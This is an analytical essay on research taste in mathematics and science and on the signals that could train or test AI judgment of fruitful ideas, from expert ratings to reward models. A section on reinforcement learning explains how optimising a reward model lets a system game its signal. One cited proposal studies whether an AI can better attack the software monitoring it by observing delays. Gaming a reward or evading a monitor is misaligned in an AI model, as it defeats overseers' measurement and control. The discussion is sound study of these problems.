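# Signals for training and testing judgment about which ideas are fruitful

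## Fruitful ideas, research taste and training signals

Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which ideas will prove fruitful. A fruitful idea is a concept, result, problem or method that makes much further worthwhile work possible. Researchers use taste when they pick a problem, referee a paper or choose one definition over another, usually years before anyone can observe whether the idea is fruitful. People who want to study taste, or to train an AI system in it, therefore work with signals, which are observable stand-ins for fruitfulness such as expert ratings, citations or the later reuse of a theorem.

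The matter became pressing in 2026, when proofs became easy to produce. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that one of its internal models had produced. The company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Roughly one problem in eleven therefore yielded a result. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

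OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, OpenAI had put the total cost of finding ten earlier results at roughly $2,000.

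In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a report carried by The Straits Times, Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that one of the October proofs would have meant "an instant Fields Medal" for a human. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, found that the release included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (Calegari, 2026) quotes this lament and tries to answer it by arguing that famous problems mark the natural boundaries of what mathematicians understand, and that getting past one is the first step into new territory.

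In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech three days after the release, Tao (2026) attributed the unease to proofs no longer being scarce. Mathematicians built their institutions and incentives for an era when proofs were rare and hard to produce. Tao argues that solving open problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy was fairly accurate while proofs were scarce, but it has become misaligned now that they are abundant, and continuing to optimise it blindly does harm. Less than four weeks before the release, in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had already objected to using open problems as a benchmark.

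Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematical videos, argues in *If math is more than proof* that a new proof used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something, but is worse evidence when a machine can generate one without understanding. He would give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how a person could have come up with an idea. He concedes that no computer will ever check such an explanation.

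The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) sees more promise in the papers themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, he expects the relevant mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the papers' ideas once they understand them. But he also reported that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards one of the solved conjectures, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. Somebody has to decide which of the 722 papers deserve months of study, which of their definitions to keep, and which problems to pose next. The same bottleneck will appear in any science where AI systems can run studies faster than people can read the reports.

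### What separates fruitfulness from other virtues

The mathematician Roman Sauer gave a good example of a fruitful method in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments on OpenAI's release. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer and Sabine Braun used the trick in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work. OpenAI's solutions then used it on two problems that, in Sauer's view, could not be farther apart.

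People often confuse fruitfulness with truth, novelty, difficulty, popularity, beauty or usefulness. Truth is the easiest of these to distinguish from fruitfulness. A statement giving the product of two particular forty-digit numbers can be true and have a short proof, yet it leads to no further ideas. A false idea can be more fruitful. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, mistakenly proposed that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether. His proposal led Peter Guthrie Tait to tabulate knots, which helped to start knot theory.

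The most admired result of the October release suggests that an idea can be fruitful without being very original. OpenAI's model proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues called the result's significance unprecedented and its practical value nil. For originality they passed on the verdict "nothing much", since the main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. Yet they could already list a follow-up preprint and four other papers in the release that cite the result. Those four came from the same OpenAI project, so they are weak evidence that anybody else can build on it. Ideas that are novel but not fruitful are more common. For example, anyone can define the whole numbers whose base-seven digits form a palindrome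 and have a prime sum, and may well be the first to do so.

Difficulty is a more contested case. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry. He declared it complete in 1983, but one case took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith another two decades. Calegari calls the classification a huge success that was also a failure, because interest in the subject cooled once its famous problem was solved. Many proofs in other fields still rely on the theorem, so whether this very hard work was fruitful depends on whether one counts uses of the theorem or looks at what happened to the field it came from.

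Magic squares have been popular for centuries, but little other mathematics depends on them. Morley's theorem, that the lines cutting a triangle's angles into thirds always meet in an equilateral triangle, strikes many people as beautiful but has remained mostly a curiosity. The October papers include a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that beats a barrier from the 1960s by a margin far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it, but he does expect the ideas in papers like it to lead to new work.

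The word "worthwhile" in the definition of fruitfulness causes trouble for every signal. A concept can lead to hundreds of papers of minor variations, and Calegari has met a distressing number of mathematicians who could not explain, even to someone slightly outside their field, why their work was interesting. Counting later work measures the "much further" part of the definition, but someone still has to judge whether that work is worthwhile. That judgment is also a matter of taste, though it is made later and with more information.

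### Taste as a predictive model

The mathematician Brett Wick defines mathematical taste in a way that suits measuring or training it. Wick's undated essay *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* describes taste as "a learned, partly-tacit predictive model" of which problems, definitions and lines of work will turn out fruitful. Wick calls an idea fruitful if it generates more mathematics, connects different areas and lasts. This is a little narrower than the definition above, since an idea that transformed a single field but affected no other would count as less fruitful.

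If taste is a prediction, only later events can fully confirm it. If it is partly tacit, that explains why mathematicians have taught it by apprenticeship instead of by rules. Wick adds that taste is partly objective, and lists five marks of tasteful mathematics: unification of things people thought separate, a sense that the definition could not have been otherwise, a tendency to open more questions than it closes, a large yield from a simple idea, and transfer to other areas. Wick says that a reader can identify all five in a text, which seems too generous, because readers of a classic already know which questions it opened and where it transferred. At publication, those two marks are forecasts, and only something like unification might be an ex-ante feature, a property that one can compute when an author first states the idea.

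DeepMind trained the chess engine, AlphaZero, by having it play against itself. Wick argues that strong human players win more by seeing which moves are worth calculating than by calculating further. AlphaZero acquired this kind of judgment and revived sacrifices that grandmasters had long dismissed. Leading players then studied its games and revised their own taste. So machines can have taste, and people can learn it from them. The analogy is weaker on how a machine might acquire taste in mathematics, because AlphaZero learned from millions of games that each ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and a new definition has no comparable result.

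### Theorems, definitions, open problems and proposals

The lack of a final score takes different forms depending on what a judge is assessing. A theorem comes with a proof, so its truth can be judged separately from its worth, and more easily. Later work that uses the theorem usually leaves a trace, in a citation or in the dependencies of a computer-checked proof. But these traces may record use of the theorem when the value lies in its proof. Roger Apéry's proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, is irrational has inspired Calegari for more than thirty years. Calegari cares little about the result itself and values the proof because it hints at a still hidden link between certain functions and arithmetic. Counting the later theorems that use the irrationality of ζ(3) would miss nearly all of this value.

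A definition is neither true nor false, so a proof checker cannot grade it. Citation counts fail for the most successful definitions because these become ordinary vocabulary. Hardly anyone who writes the word "group", for example, cites Galois. A formal library, which is a collection of definitions and theorems whose proofs a computer has checked, records each use of a definition.

An open problem can be fruitful even while it is unsolved, because people invent new methods as they try to solve it. Henry Wilton, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, calls open problems a resource that mathematicians developed over decades or even centuries, which gives them structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Nicholas Williams, in the same collection, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. A signal that counts solved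 problems misses the value of open problems and of formulating good conjectures.

A research proposal has an outcome only if somebody carries it out, and that outcome depends on the people and the money as well as the idea. A model trained on the results of funded proposals has no data on what the rejected ones would have produced. Expert ratings cover both funded and rejected proposals, but these ratings are predictions rather than results.

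### Reward models and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes, say, sixteen attempts at a task, and some procedure gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, then repeats the cycle many thousands of times. In mathematics, the reward can come from a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof. Tao says mathematical problem-solving was so amenable to machine learning because of this objective verifiability, the ease of putting proofs into digital form, and the large supply of good data. Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is but, as Tao also observes, disagree about which mathematics is fruitful.

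Where no checker exists, developers can train a reward model: a model that predicts a signal and whose output then serves as the reward for training another model. A common recipe starts from pairs. For each pair of items A and B, the data record which one the signal ranks higher, for instance the paper that experts preferred. The reward model gives each item a score r, and the recipe turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

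P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the rankings in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

The usual measure of such a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the item that the signal ranks higher. Random guessing scores 50%. A score means little unless we know how the testers chose the pairs, since almost any judge can tell a landmark paper from a homework exercise. Pairwise accuracy also measures only agreement with the signal, so a judge could predict citations perfectly and still have poor taste.

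Researchers use an evaluation signal only to measure a model, whereas they optimise the model to score well on a training signal. Errors in the signal matter much more in training. Suppose a reward model scores papers sensibly except for one worthless paper in a thousand, which it ranks above all the good ones. A test on 200 pairs would probably contain no such paper, so the reward model would pass. If a generator then wrote 100,000 mostly worthless papers, the reward model would misjudge about 100 of them in this way. If researchers kept the 100 papers with the highest scores, nearly all of them would be these misjudged papers. Reinforcement learning would make the problem worse, because each round makes such papers more probable in the next.

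Gaming a signal means raising it without raising the fruitfulness it stands for, and as the example shows, this can happen without intent. (A later section covers the theory of how signals fail under this sort of pressure.) The two uses are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. A laboratory that builds twenty models and releases the one with the best test score has begun to optimise against that test, if only mildly.

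### Four questions for every signal

1. Does the signal track fruitfulness, or does it follow one of the neighbouring virtues, such as difficulty or popularity?
2. How soon does it arrive? Galois died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published the main work in 1846, and groups became central to mathematics only decades after that. No one can train a model on a reward with that delay, although old cases can still serve for tests.
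3. How many cases does it cover? Training needs thousands of examples at the least, and famous successes number far fewer. They also come without a matching record of the ideas that looked equally good and led nowhere.
4. What is the cheapest way to raise it falsely? For an evaluation signal the answer may never matter. For a training signal it is a fair prediction of what the model will end up doing.

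A machine-checked proof does very well on two of the four, because the verdict comes quickly and is available for any statement that someone can write in a formal language. But it shows only that a statement is true, not that it is fruitful, and the easiest way to raise the count of checked theorems is to prove many trivial ones. Someone might also formalise a statement slightly easier than the one mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues see little room for that in the 7/8 theorem on the zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the existing definition of the function in Mathlib, the main formal library for Lean.

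## The reasons mathematicians and scientists give for valuing an idea

Mathematicians have often tried to put their taste into words, though it may be partly tacit. The best-known attempt is by Henri Poincaré, who worked in almost every branch of mathematics around 1900. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Henri Poincaré*, he wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that there are infinitely many of them and most are of no interest. He therefore described invention as "discernment, choice."

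Poincaré (1908), in *The future of Mathematics*, proposed measuring the importance of a fact by the amount of thought it saves. Whoever first worked out with pebbles that 6 times 7 is 42, and recorded it, saved everyone else the two minutes it took. A good term can save as much thought. Once someone had coined "uniform convergence", mathematicians no longer had to repeat a whole class of long arguments. Poincaré most valued results that connect facts long known but apparently unrelated. The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher later built theories of explanation on this idea.

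Poincaré also gave a reason to expect elegant work to be fruitful. A reader who can take in a whole proof at a glance can see which parts to change for a similar problem, whereas someone with a long calculation may have to start again. If that is right, elegance, which can be judged before anyone reuses the work, should predict reuse, and somebody could test this. OpenAI's model has applied Roman Sauer's favourite trick to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as problems get, which counts against Poincaré's view that machines could grasp "the bare fact" but never an unexpected connection.

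In 1940, the number theorist G. H. Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant if it has natural and illuminating links to many others. His example of a theorem that is not serious was a mildly surprising fact from which nothing follows: 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089).

Hardy thought that significance required generality and depth. A general idea is used in many different kinds of proof, though too much generality makes an idea insipid. Depth depends on how far into the underlying ideas a mathematician has to go. Proving that there are infinitely many primes requires only divisibility, but estimating how many primes are below a large number requires the theory of functions. Hardy distinguished depth from difficulty. He considered the ideas behind the proof that √2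 is irrational deep, though no modern mathematician finds them hard.

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' success depends on whether their work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. Thurston listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best linear approximation near a point. The differences between them start to disappear when someone writes them as formal definitions. A formal library could therefore include the derivative but leave out much of what Thurston valued.

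Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article on rigour and speculation had provoked Thurston's essay, objected in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from personal experience to the needs of others. The same caution applies to Poincaré and Hardy. Hanna and Larvor observe in *As Thurston Says* that educators and philosophers have cited Thurston's essay hundreds of times. They contrast it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of digital technology suggests a very different picture of mathematics.

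### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers asks readers to weigh two statements: that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both, but theory-builders such as Michael Atiyah put understanding first, while problem-solvers such as Paul Erdős put the problems first. Atiyah claimed never to have started with any particular goal except understanding mathematics.

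When Gowers wrote, around 2000, theory-building was the more fashionable approach. Many theory-builders considered combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, peripheral and little more than a collection of isolated results. Such a collection would be nearly worthless by Poincaré's standard.

Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, answers with a result by Erdős. It concerns N points, with every pair joined by a red or blue line. If N is large enough, some group of k points must have all its connecting lines in one colour, and Erdős wanted to know how large N can get before this becomes unavoidable. His method was to choose each line's colour by tossing a coin.

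When k = 10 and N = 100, any ten points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that a random colouring makes all 45 the same colour is 2 × (1/2)^45, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to pick ten points from a hundred. The expected number of single-coloured groups is therefore just under one, so at least one colouring has none. For general k, the same reasoning shows that N can reach at least 2^(k/2).

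According to Gowers, this result is famous because people learned from it to find an object by choosing one at random, which made many apparently impossible problems almost trivial. Its fame does not come from its applications or its difficulty, and it did not settle a long-standing problem. Gowers argues that such principles organise combinatorics as general theorems organise other fields, but that they are vaguer and mathematicians rarely state them as theorems. A model that judged papers by their theorem statements would therefore miss these principles.

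Opinion of combinatorics has since risen. Endre Szemerédi won the 2012 Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, largely for work in the field. His best-known theorem states that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every length. Tao describes the theorem's influence in *What is good mathematics?* (2007). To prove the theorem, Szemerédi found a way to approximate any very large network by a simple model, which other people then used in an enormous number of unexpected ways. Hillel Furstenberg later found a completely different proof using ergodic theory, and his method led to theorems that nobody could prove by elementary means when Tao wrote the essay.

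Tao uses this history to conjecture, tentatively, that the many kinds of good mathematics may be aspects of a single quality, because good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds. He lists 21 kinds, including good exposition, good technique, depth and beauty, and concedes that there is no obvious way to rank them on one scale. One celebrated theorem is weak evidence for the conjecture, since Tao chose it knowing how it had turned out.

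The list would also be hard to turn into a fixed scoring rule because, in Tao's view, what counts as good depends on the state of the field. One field may need solutions to pressing problems, while another needs a theory to organise the results it already has. A field that keeps recasting old results in ever more technical frameworks can appear productive while it declines. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains that solving problems could stand in for the other goals for so long because progress on one usually brought progress on the rest.

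### Fruitfulness in the philosophy of science

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn counted fruitfulness among five standard criteria for choosing between theories, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. By his definition, a fruitful theory reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relationships among known ones. Scientists who share all five criteria can still reasonably disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and they often conflict.

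Kuhn's main example is the choice between Copernicus's sun-centred system and Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Copernicus's system was at first no more accurate, and it was inconsistent with accepted physics, in which a stationary earth helped to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. It was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the broad pattern of the planet's motion, but predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

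Combining several criteria into one ranking is also difficult. Suppose three theories are ranked A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on scope; and C, A, B on simplicity. Two criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote gives no consistent ranking. In *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, Marcoci and Nguyen discuss Samir Okasha's argument that this problem is general. Okasha applied a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that every rule based on rankings alone violates at least one of a few plausible conditions, such as that no single criterion should always decide. Marcoci and Nguyen reply that the threat disappears if one takes seriously the subjective element that Kuhn allowed for. A reward model avoids the theorem more crudely, by giving each item a number. It trades one virtue off against another at rates learned from whoever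 supplied the rankings.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos assessed whole research programmes instead of single theories. In a programme, scientists protect a hard core of assumptions by adjusting other hypotheses around it. Lakatos called the programme progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate known facts. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and postulated an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also postulated a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no deadline for the recovery. Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists cannot use such a standard to decide what to do now.

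Jamie Tappenden, a philosopher of mathematics, has asked what makes a definition natural or fruitful. Schoolchildren learn that a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. Under another definition, a number above 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions pick out the same primes among the whole numbers, but not among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole. There, 2 meets the first definition because it cannot be factored further. It fails the second because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but divides neither of those factors. Algebraists adopted the second definition because more of the theory generalises from it. Tappenden argues that such a judgment is more than a matter of convenience, since later mathematics can show it to be right or wrong.

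### Disputes and reversals

William Rowan Hamilton discovered the quaternions in 1843 and devoted the next two decades to them. They are numbers with four parts, one real and three that are multiples of different square roots of −1. Peter Guthrie Tait became their chief advocate. If two quaternions u and v have no real part, their product is −u·v + u×v, a number plus a vector. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside independently treated these two pieces as separate products, which gave physicists the vector algebra that students learn today.

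Tait called Gibbs's vector system "a sort of hermaphrodite monster". Lord Kelvin, Tait's friend and co-author, thought quaternions had been an unmixed evil to everyone who touched them. Both sides could have appealed to Poincaré, since the quaternion product unifies two operations but vectors save more thought in everyday calculations. Physicists had mostly settled on vectors by about 1910. In 1985 Ken Shoemake showed how to animate smooth rotations with quaternions, and programmers now use them routinely in computer graphics and spacecraft control. A judge's verdict on quaternions would have depended heavily on whether the year was 1860, 1910 or 2000.

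Category theory, a language for comparing whole families of mathematical structures, also divided mathematicians when Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945. Some saw little content in it, and people still jokingly call it "abstract nonsense", although Alexander Grothendieck made it central to algebraic geometry from the late 1950s. Mathematicians' tastes still differ on this. Corfield (2007) remarked in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, a post on a blog popular with category theorists, that Tao's blog had "a different aesthetic to the one largely admired here".

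The early enthusiasm for catastrophe theory did not last. René Thom classified the ways in which a smoothly changing system can suddenly jump, and in the 1970s Christopher Zeeman applied the classification to subjects as varied as aggression in dogs and prison riots. Critics attacked these applications before the decade was over. Davis and Mumford (2008), in *Henri's Crystal Ball*, call the theory's elegance obvious but its applicability uncertain, because it does not specify particular equations. Singularity theory, the mathematics underlying it, continued to thrive. So the theory's elegance was a good guide to the value of the pure mathematics but a poor guide to the value of the applications.

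### The argument from hindsight

These reversals suggest a sceptical argument, which would rule out any training signal for taste:

1. The fruitfulness of an idea lies in the later work that it makes possible.
2. That later work does not exist when someone has to decide whether to pursue the idea.
3. Only something that carries information about the later work, and is available at the time of the decision, can teach anyone to decide well.
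4. Nothing available at that time carries such information.

Therefore nothing can teach the choice.

Hardy would have rejected the claim that an idea's fruitfulness, or at least its value, lies in later work. He thought a theorem was serious from the start because of the ideas it connects. Its consequences were only evidence of that seriousness, just as Shakespeare's influence on English is not what made him the better poet. This view would defeat the argument if anyone could measure seriousness directly, but Hardy thought that recognising it took many years of working with mathematical ideas. Anyone who defines fruitfulness by later work has to accept the first premise. Even then, an idea may make work possible that nobody ever does.

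The later work usually does not exist yet. Poincaré's favourite results are a partial exception, because they bring order to facts already known, and a reader can see this at once.

The third premise is true only if we read "available" generously. A weather forecaster cannot observe tomorrow's rain but can learn from thousands of past days when the pressure fell and rain did or did not follow. Similarly, a model could learn from old ideas whose outcomes are known and apply that to the features of a new idea whose outcome does not exist yet.

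The remaining claim, that nothing available in advance carries information about later work, is empirical. Poincaré thought the way to foresee the future of mathematics was to study its history and present condition, and he tried this in the 1908 lecture. Davis and Mumford checked the results a century later. They found him quite successful in number theory, where his remark about the parallel between congruences (equations that consider only remainders) and ordinary algebraic equations seemed to them to foreshadow André Weil's work. But much of the lecture was so vague that they had to guess what he meant, and they admit to reading some of it sympathetically. They also note that a report David Hilbert had already published contained clearer leads to some of the later developments. This is weak evidence of foresight, but it counts against the claim, as does later evidence that models can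 predict early which results mathematicians will single out.

Past cases can teach a model how much weight to give a feature only if they include failures. A model trained on category theory but not on the failed applications of catastrophe theory would give elegance too much weight. Standards also change. Poincaré pointed out that the Greeks accepted only solutions by ruler and compass, that later mathematicians accepted roots and then more general functions, and that the "insoluble" problems became the most interesting. A model trained before such a change could underrate the work that brings it about.

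### How pursuit creates fruitfulness

A more troublesome objection is that a community's decision to pursue an idea partly creates the fruitfulness it later observes. Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that colleagues began to warn students off the subject. People told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field", and within a couple of years researchers had started to leave it in large numbers. Thurston blamed papers that outsiders found hard to learn from and the lack of credit left for anyone else, not a shortage of ideas. He also thought important developments in neighbouring areas would have come much sooner if people had stayed.

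Thurston behaved differently with his next subject. The geometrization conjecture proposes that every three-dimensional space has a certain geometric structure, and it went against thirty years of trends in topology. Thurston sent out notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He concentrated on explaining the background and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, which left room for others, and the field thrived. A model trained on later work would learn from these two cases that foliations were the less fruitful subject, although Thurston's conduct accounts for part of the difference. It is impossible to say how much, because the subjects also differed.

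Kuhn describes the same effect in astronomy. Copernicus's system became more accurate than Ptolemy's only after Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If nobody had chosen the system for reasons other than accuracy, it would not have been improved, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. Davis and Mumford wonder whether prominent mathematicians seem to predict the future well partly because their own lines of thought shape it. In a 2012 prize response, reprinted in part in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston went further and said that mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new".

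Suppose that two ideas would each yield one worthwhile result per ten researcher-years. If one attracts 200 researcher-years and the other 20, the record shows twenty results for the first and two for the second. A model trained on that record learns to recognise whatever made the first idea popular. Dividing results by effort would correct the error in this example, but in practice researchers choose an idea partly because it is promising, so the division would also remove some information about which ideas are fruitful.

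Still, attention cannot make every idea fruitful. Catastrophe theory received plenty of attention, but many of its applications produced little of value. Twenty years of work by Hamilton and long advocacy by Tait did not persuade physicists to adopt quaternions. By contrast, Thurston's geometrization conjecture turned out to be true. Grigori Perelman proved it in full in 2002 and 2003, using a quite different method from Thurston's own proof of a special case.

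The rejoinder therefore shows that a model trained on later work learns to predict a mixture of an idea's promise and its reception, but not that training is impossible. This problem grows once people act on the predictions. If funders follow a model's rankings, the ideas it ranks highly will get more attention and produce more work, which will make the model seem better at judging promise than it is. A funder could check for this by choosing some projects at random from across the rankings, giving them equal support, and seeing whether the highly ranked ones still produced more.

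## Expert ratings and surveys

Expert ratings made before anyone pursues an idea cannot reflect the effort that people put into it later. They are also available within weeks. Their main weakness is that a different expert might have rated the idea differently. How much experts agree therefore limits how informative one rating can be, although experts can also agree and all be wrong.

### Two committees for the same papers

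NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2014, when it was called NIPS, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 of the papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rates would have disagreed on about 64 papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

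The conference received more than five times as many submissions by 2021, when it repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and the organisers again estimated that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the reviewer and not from anything other reviewers also saw in the paper. This can be converted into pairwise accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability

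1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Here ρ is 0.5, which gives 67%. Averaging three reviewers cuts the subjective share to a quarter, and two such panels would agree on 77% of pairs. A survey of authors at the 2021 conference fits this estimate. Authors who ranked their own submissions disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time, and co-authors disagreed with each other about as often. A model that matches one reviewer's ordering on two pairs in three may therefore be doing as well as a second reviewer would.

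Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes correlations harder to detect. But research taste is mostly needed to tell good ideas from excellent ones, and the comparison gave no evidence that these scores help with that.

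Grant reviewers have a somewhat better record. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after they adjusted for the applicants' track records. The study covered only funded projects, so it cannot show whether reviewers were right about the proposals they rejected. Citations are also an imperfect measure of fruitfulness, for reasons covered in a later section.

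### Ratings of interest

Some researchers have simply asked experts how interesting they find an idea. In 2024 Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn used a language model and a network of concepts from 58 million papers to write project ideas tailored to particular scientists. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these ideas from 1 to 5, and gave about a quarter of them a 4 or a 5. Both a small neural network trained on the ratings and an off-the-shelf language model predicted the leaders' interest better than chance.

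Because each leader rated ideas written for them personally, the survey cannot show how much leaders agree. It also measures leaders' interest in working on an idea, which is different from whether the idea would be fruitful. Interest still has some bearing on fruitfulness, since an idea that nobody wants to pursue will produce no later work.

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate mathematics problems. Sixty-three people with college-level mathematics, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, each saw ten problems based on American school competitions. They had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

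The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages, depending on the model. The averages from half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. However, there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", which almost any judge would rate near the bottom.

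The models did worse in other respects. They did not reproduce the spread of human opinion. On a given problem, GPT-5's ratings would have to move by 21 points on average to match the human ones, compared with 9.5 points between two halves of the human group. The models' interest ratings also mostly followed their difficulty ratings. A typical participant's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings, but for the reasoning models the figure was 90% or more, so using such a model to choose problems would largely mean choosing hard ones.

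The third failure matters most for training. Mishra and colleagues asked three models to write interesting competition problems, discarded the invalid ones, and had 30 new participants rate the rest. Models that had predicted people's interest in human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting interest in these. Even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ones, and the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. A reward model scores text written by another model, so good performance on human-written work is not enough.

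Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The contestants disagreed widely about how much each reason mattered, such as the problem having a simple and elegant statement. Most models gave only one or two different answers when asked the same question 50 times. Neither group of people consisted of research mathematicians, and competition problems have known solutions, so rating them doesn't require judging what research they might lead to.

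Pedro Quaresma, Pierluigi Graziani and Stefano Nicoletti have argued that surveys are unavoidable in geometry, where programs can generate theorems in bulk. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-generating program, whether it will ever produce an interesting theorem, and they proposed asking experts instead. The proof does not rule out having a machine judge a theorem that has already been produced. It concerns what arbitrary programs will eventually do, and almost any question of that kind is undecidable, including whether a program will ever print the number 7.

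### Getting experts to agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, generated questions that might have motivated these proposals, and wrote 135 new proposals from 45 such questions. One was to measure whether an AI system is more successful at attacking the software that monitors it if the system can observe side effects such as delays.

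Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four working on each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, so partners could not raise the measured agreement just by persuading each other.

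When all four worked alone, agreement was 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. It was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The full breakdown suggests that the discussion did less than this rise implies:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
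| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. It rose only among confident judgments, from 59% to 68%. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, and with samples of that size the rise could easily be chance. Discussion may have helped researchers recognize when their confidence was justified, but there are too few data to establish this.

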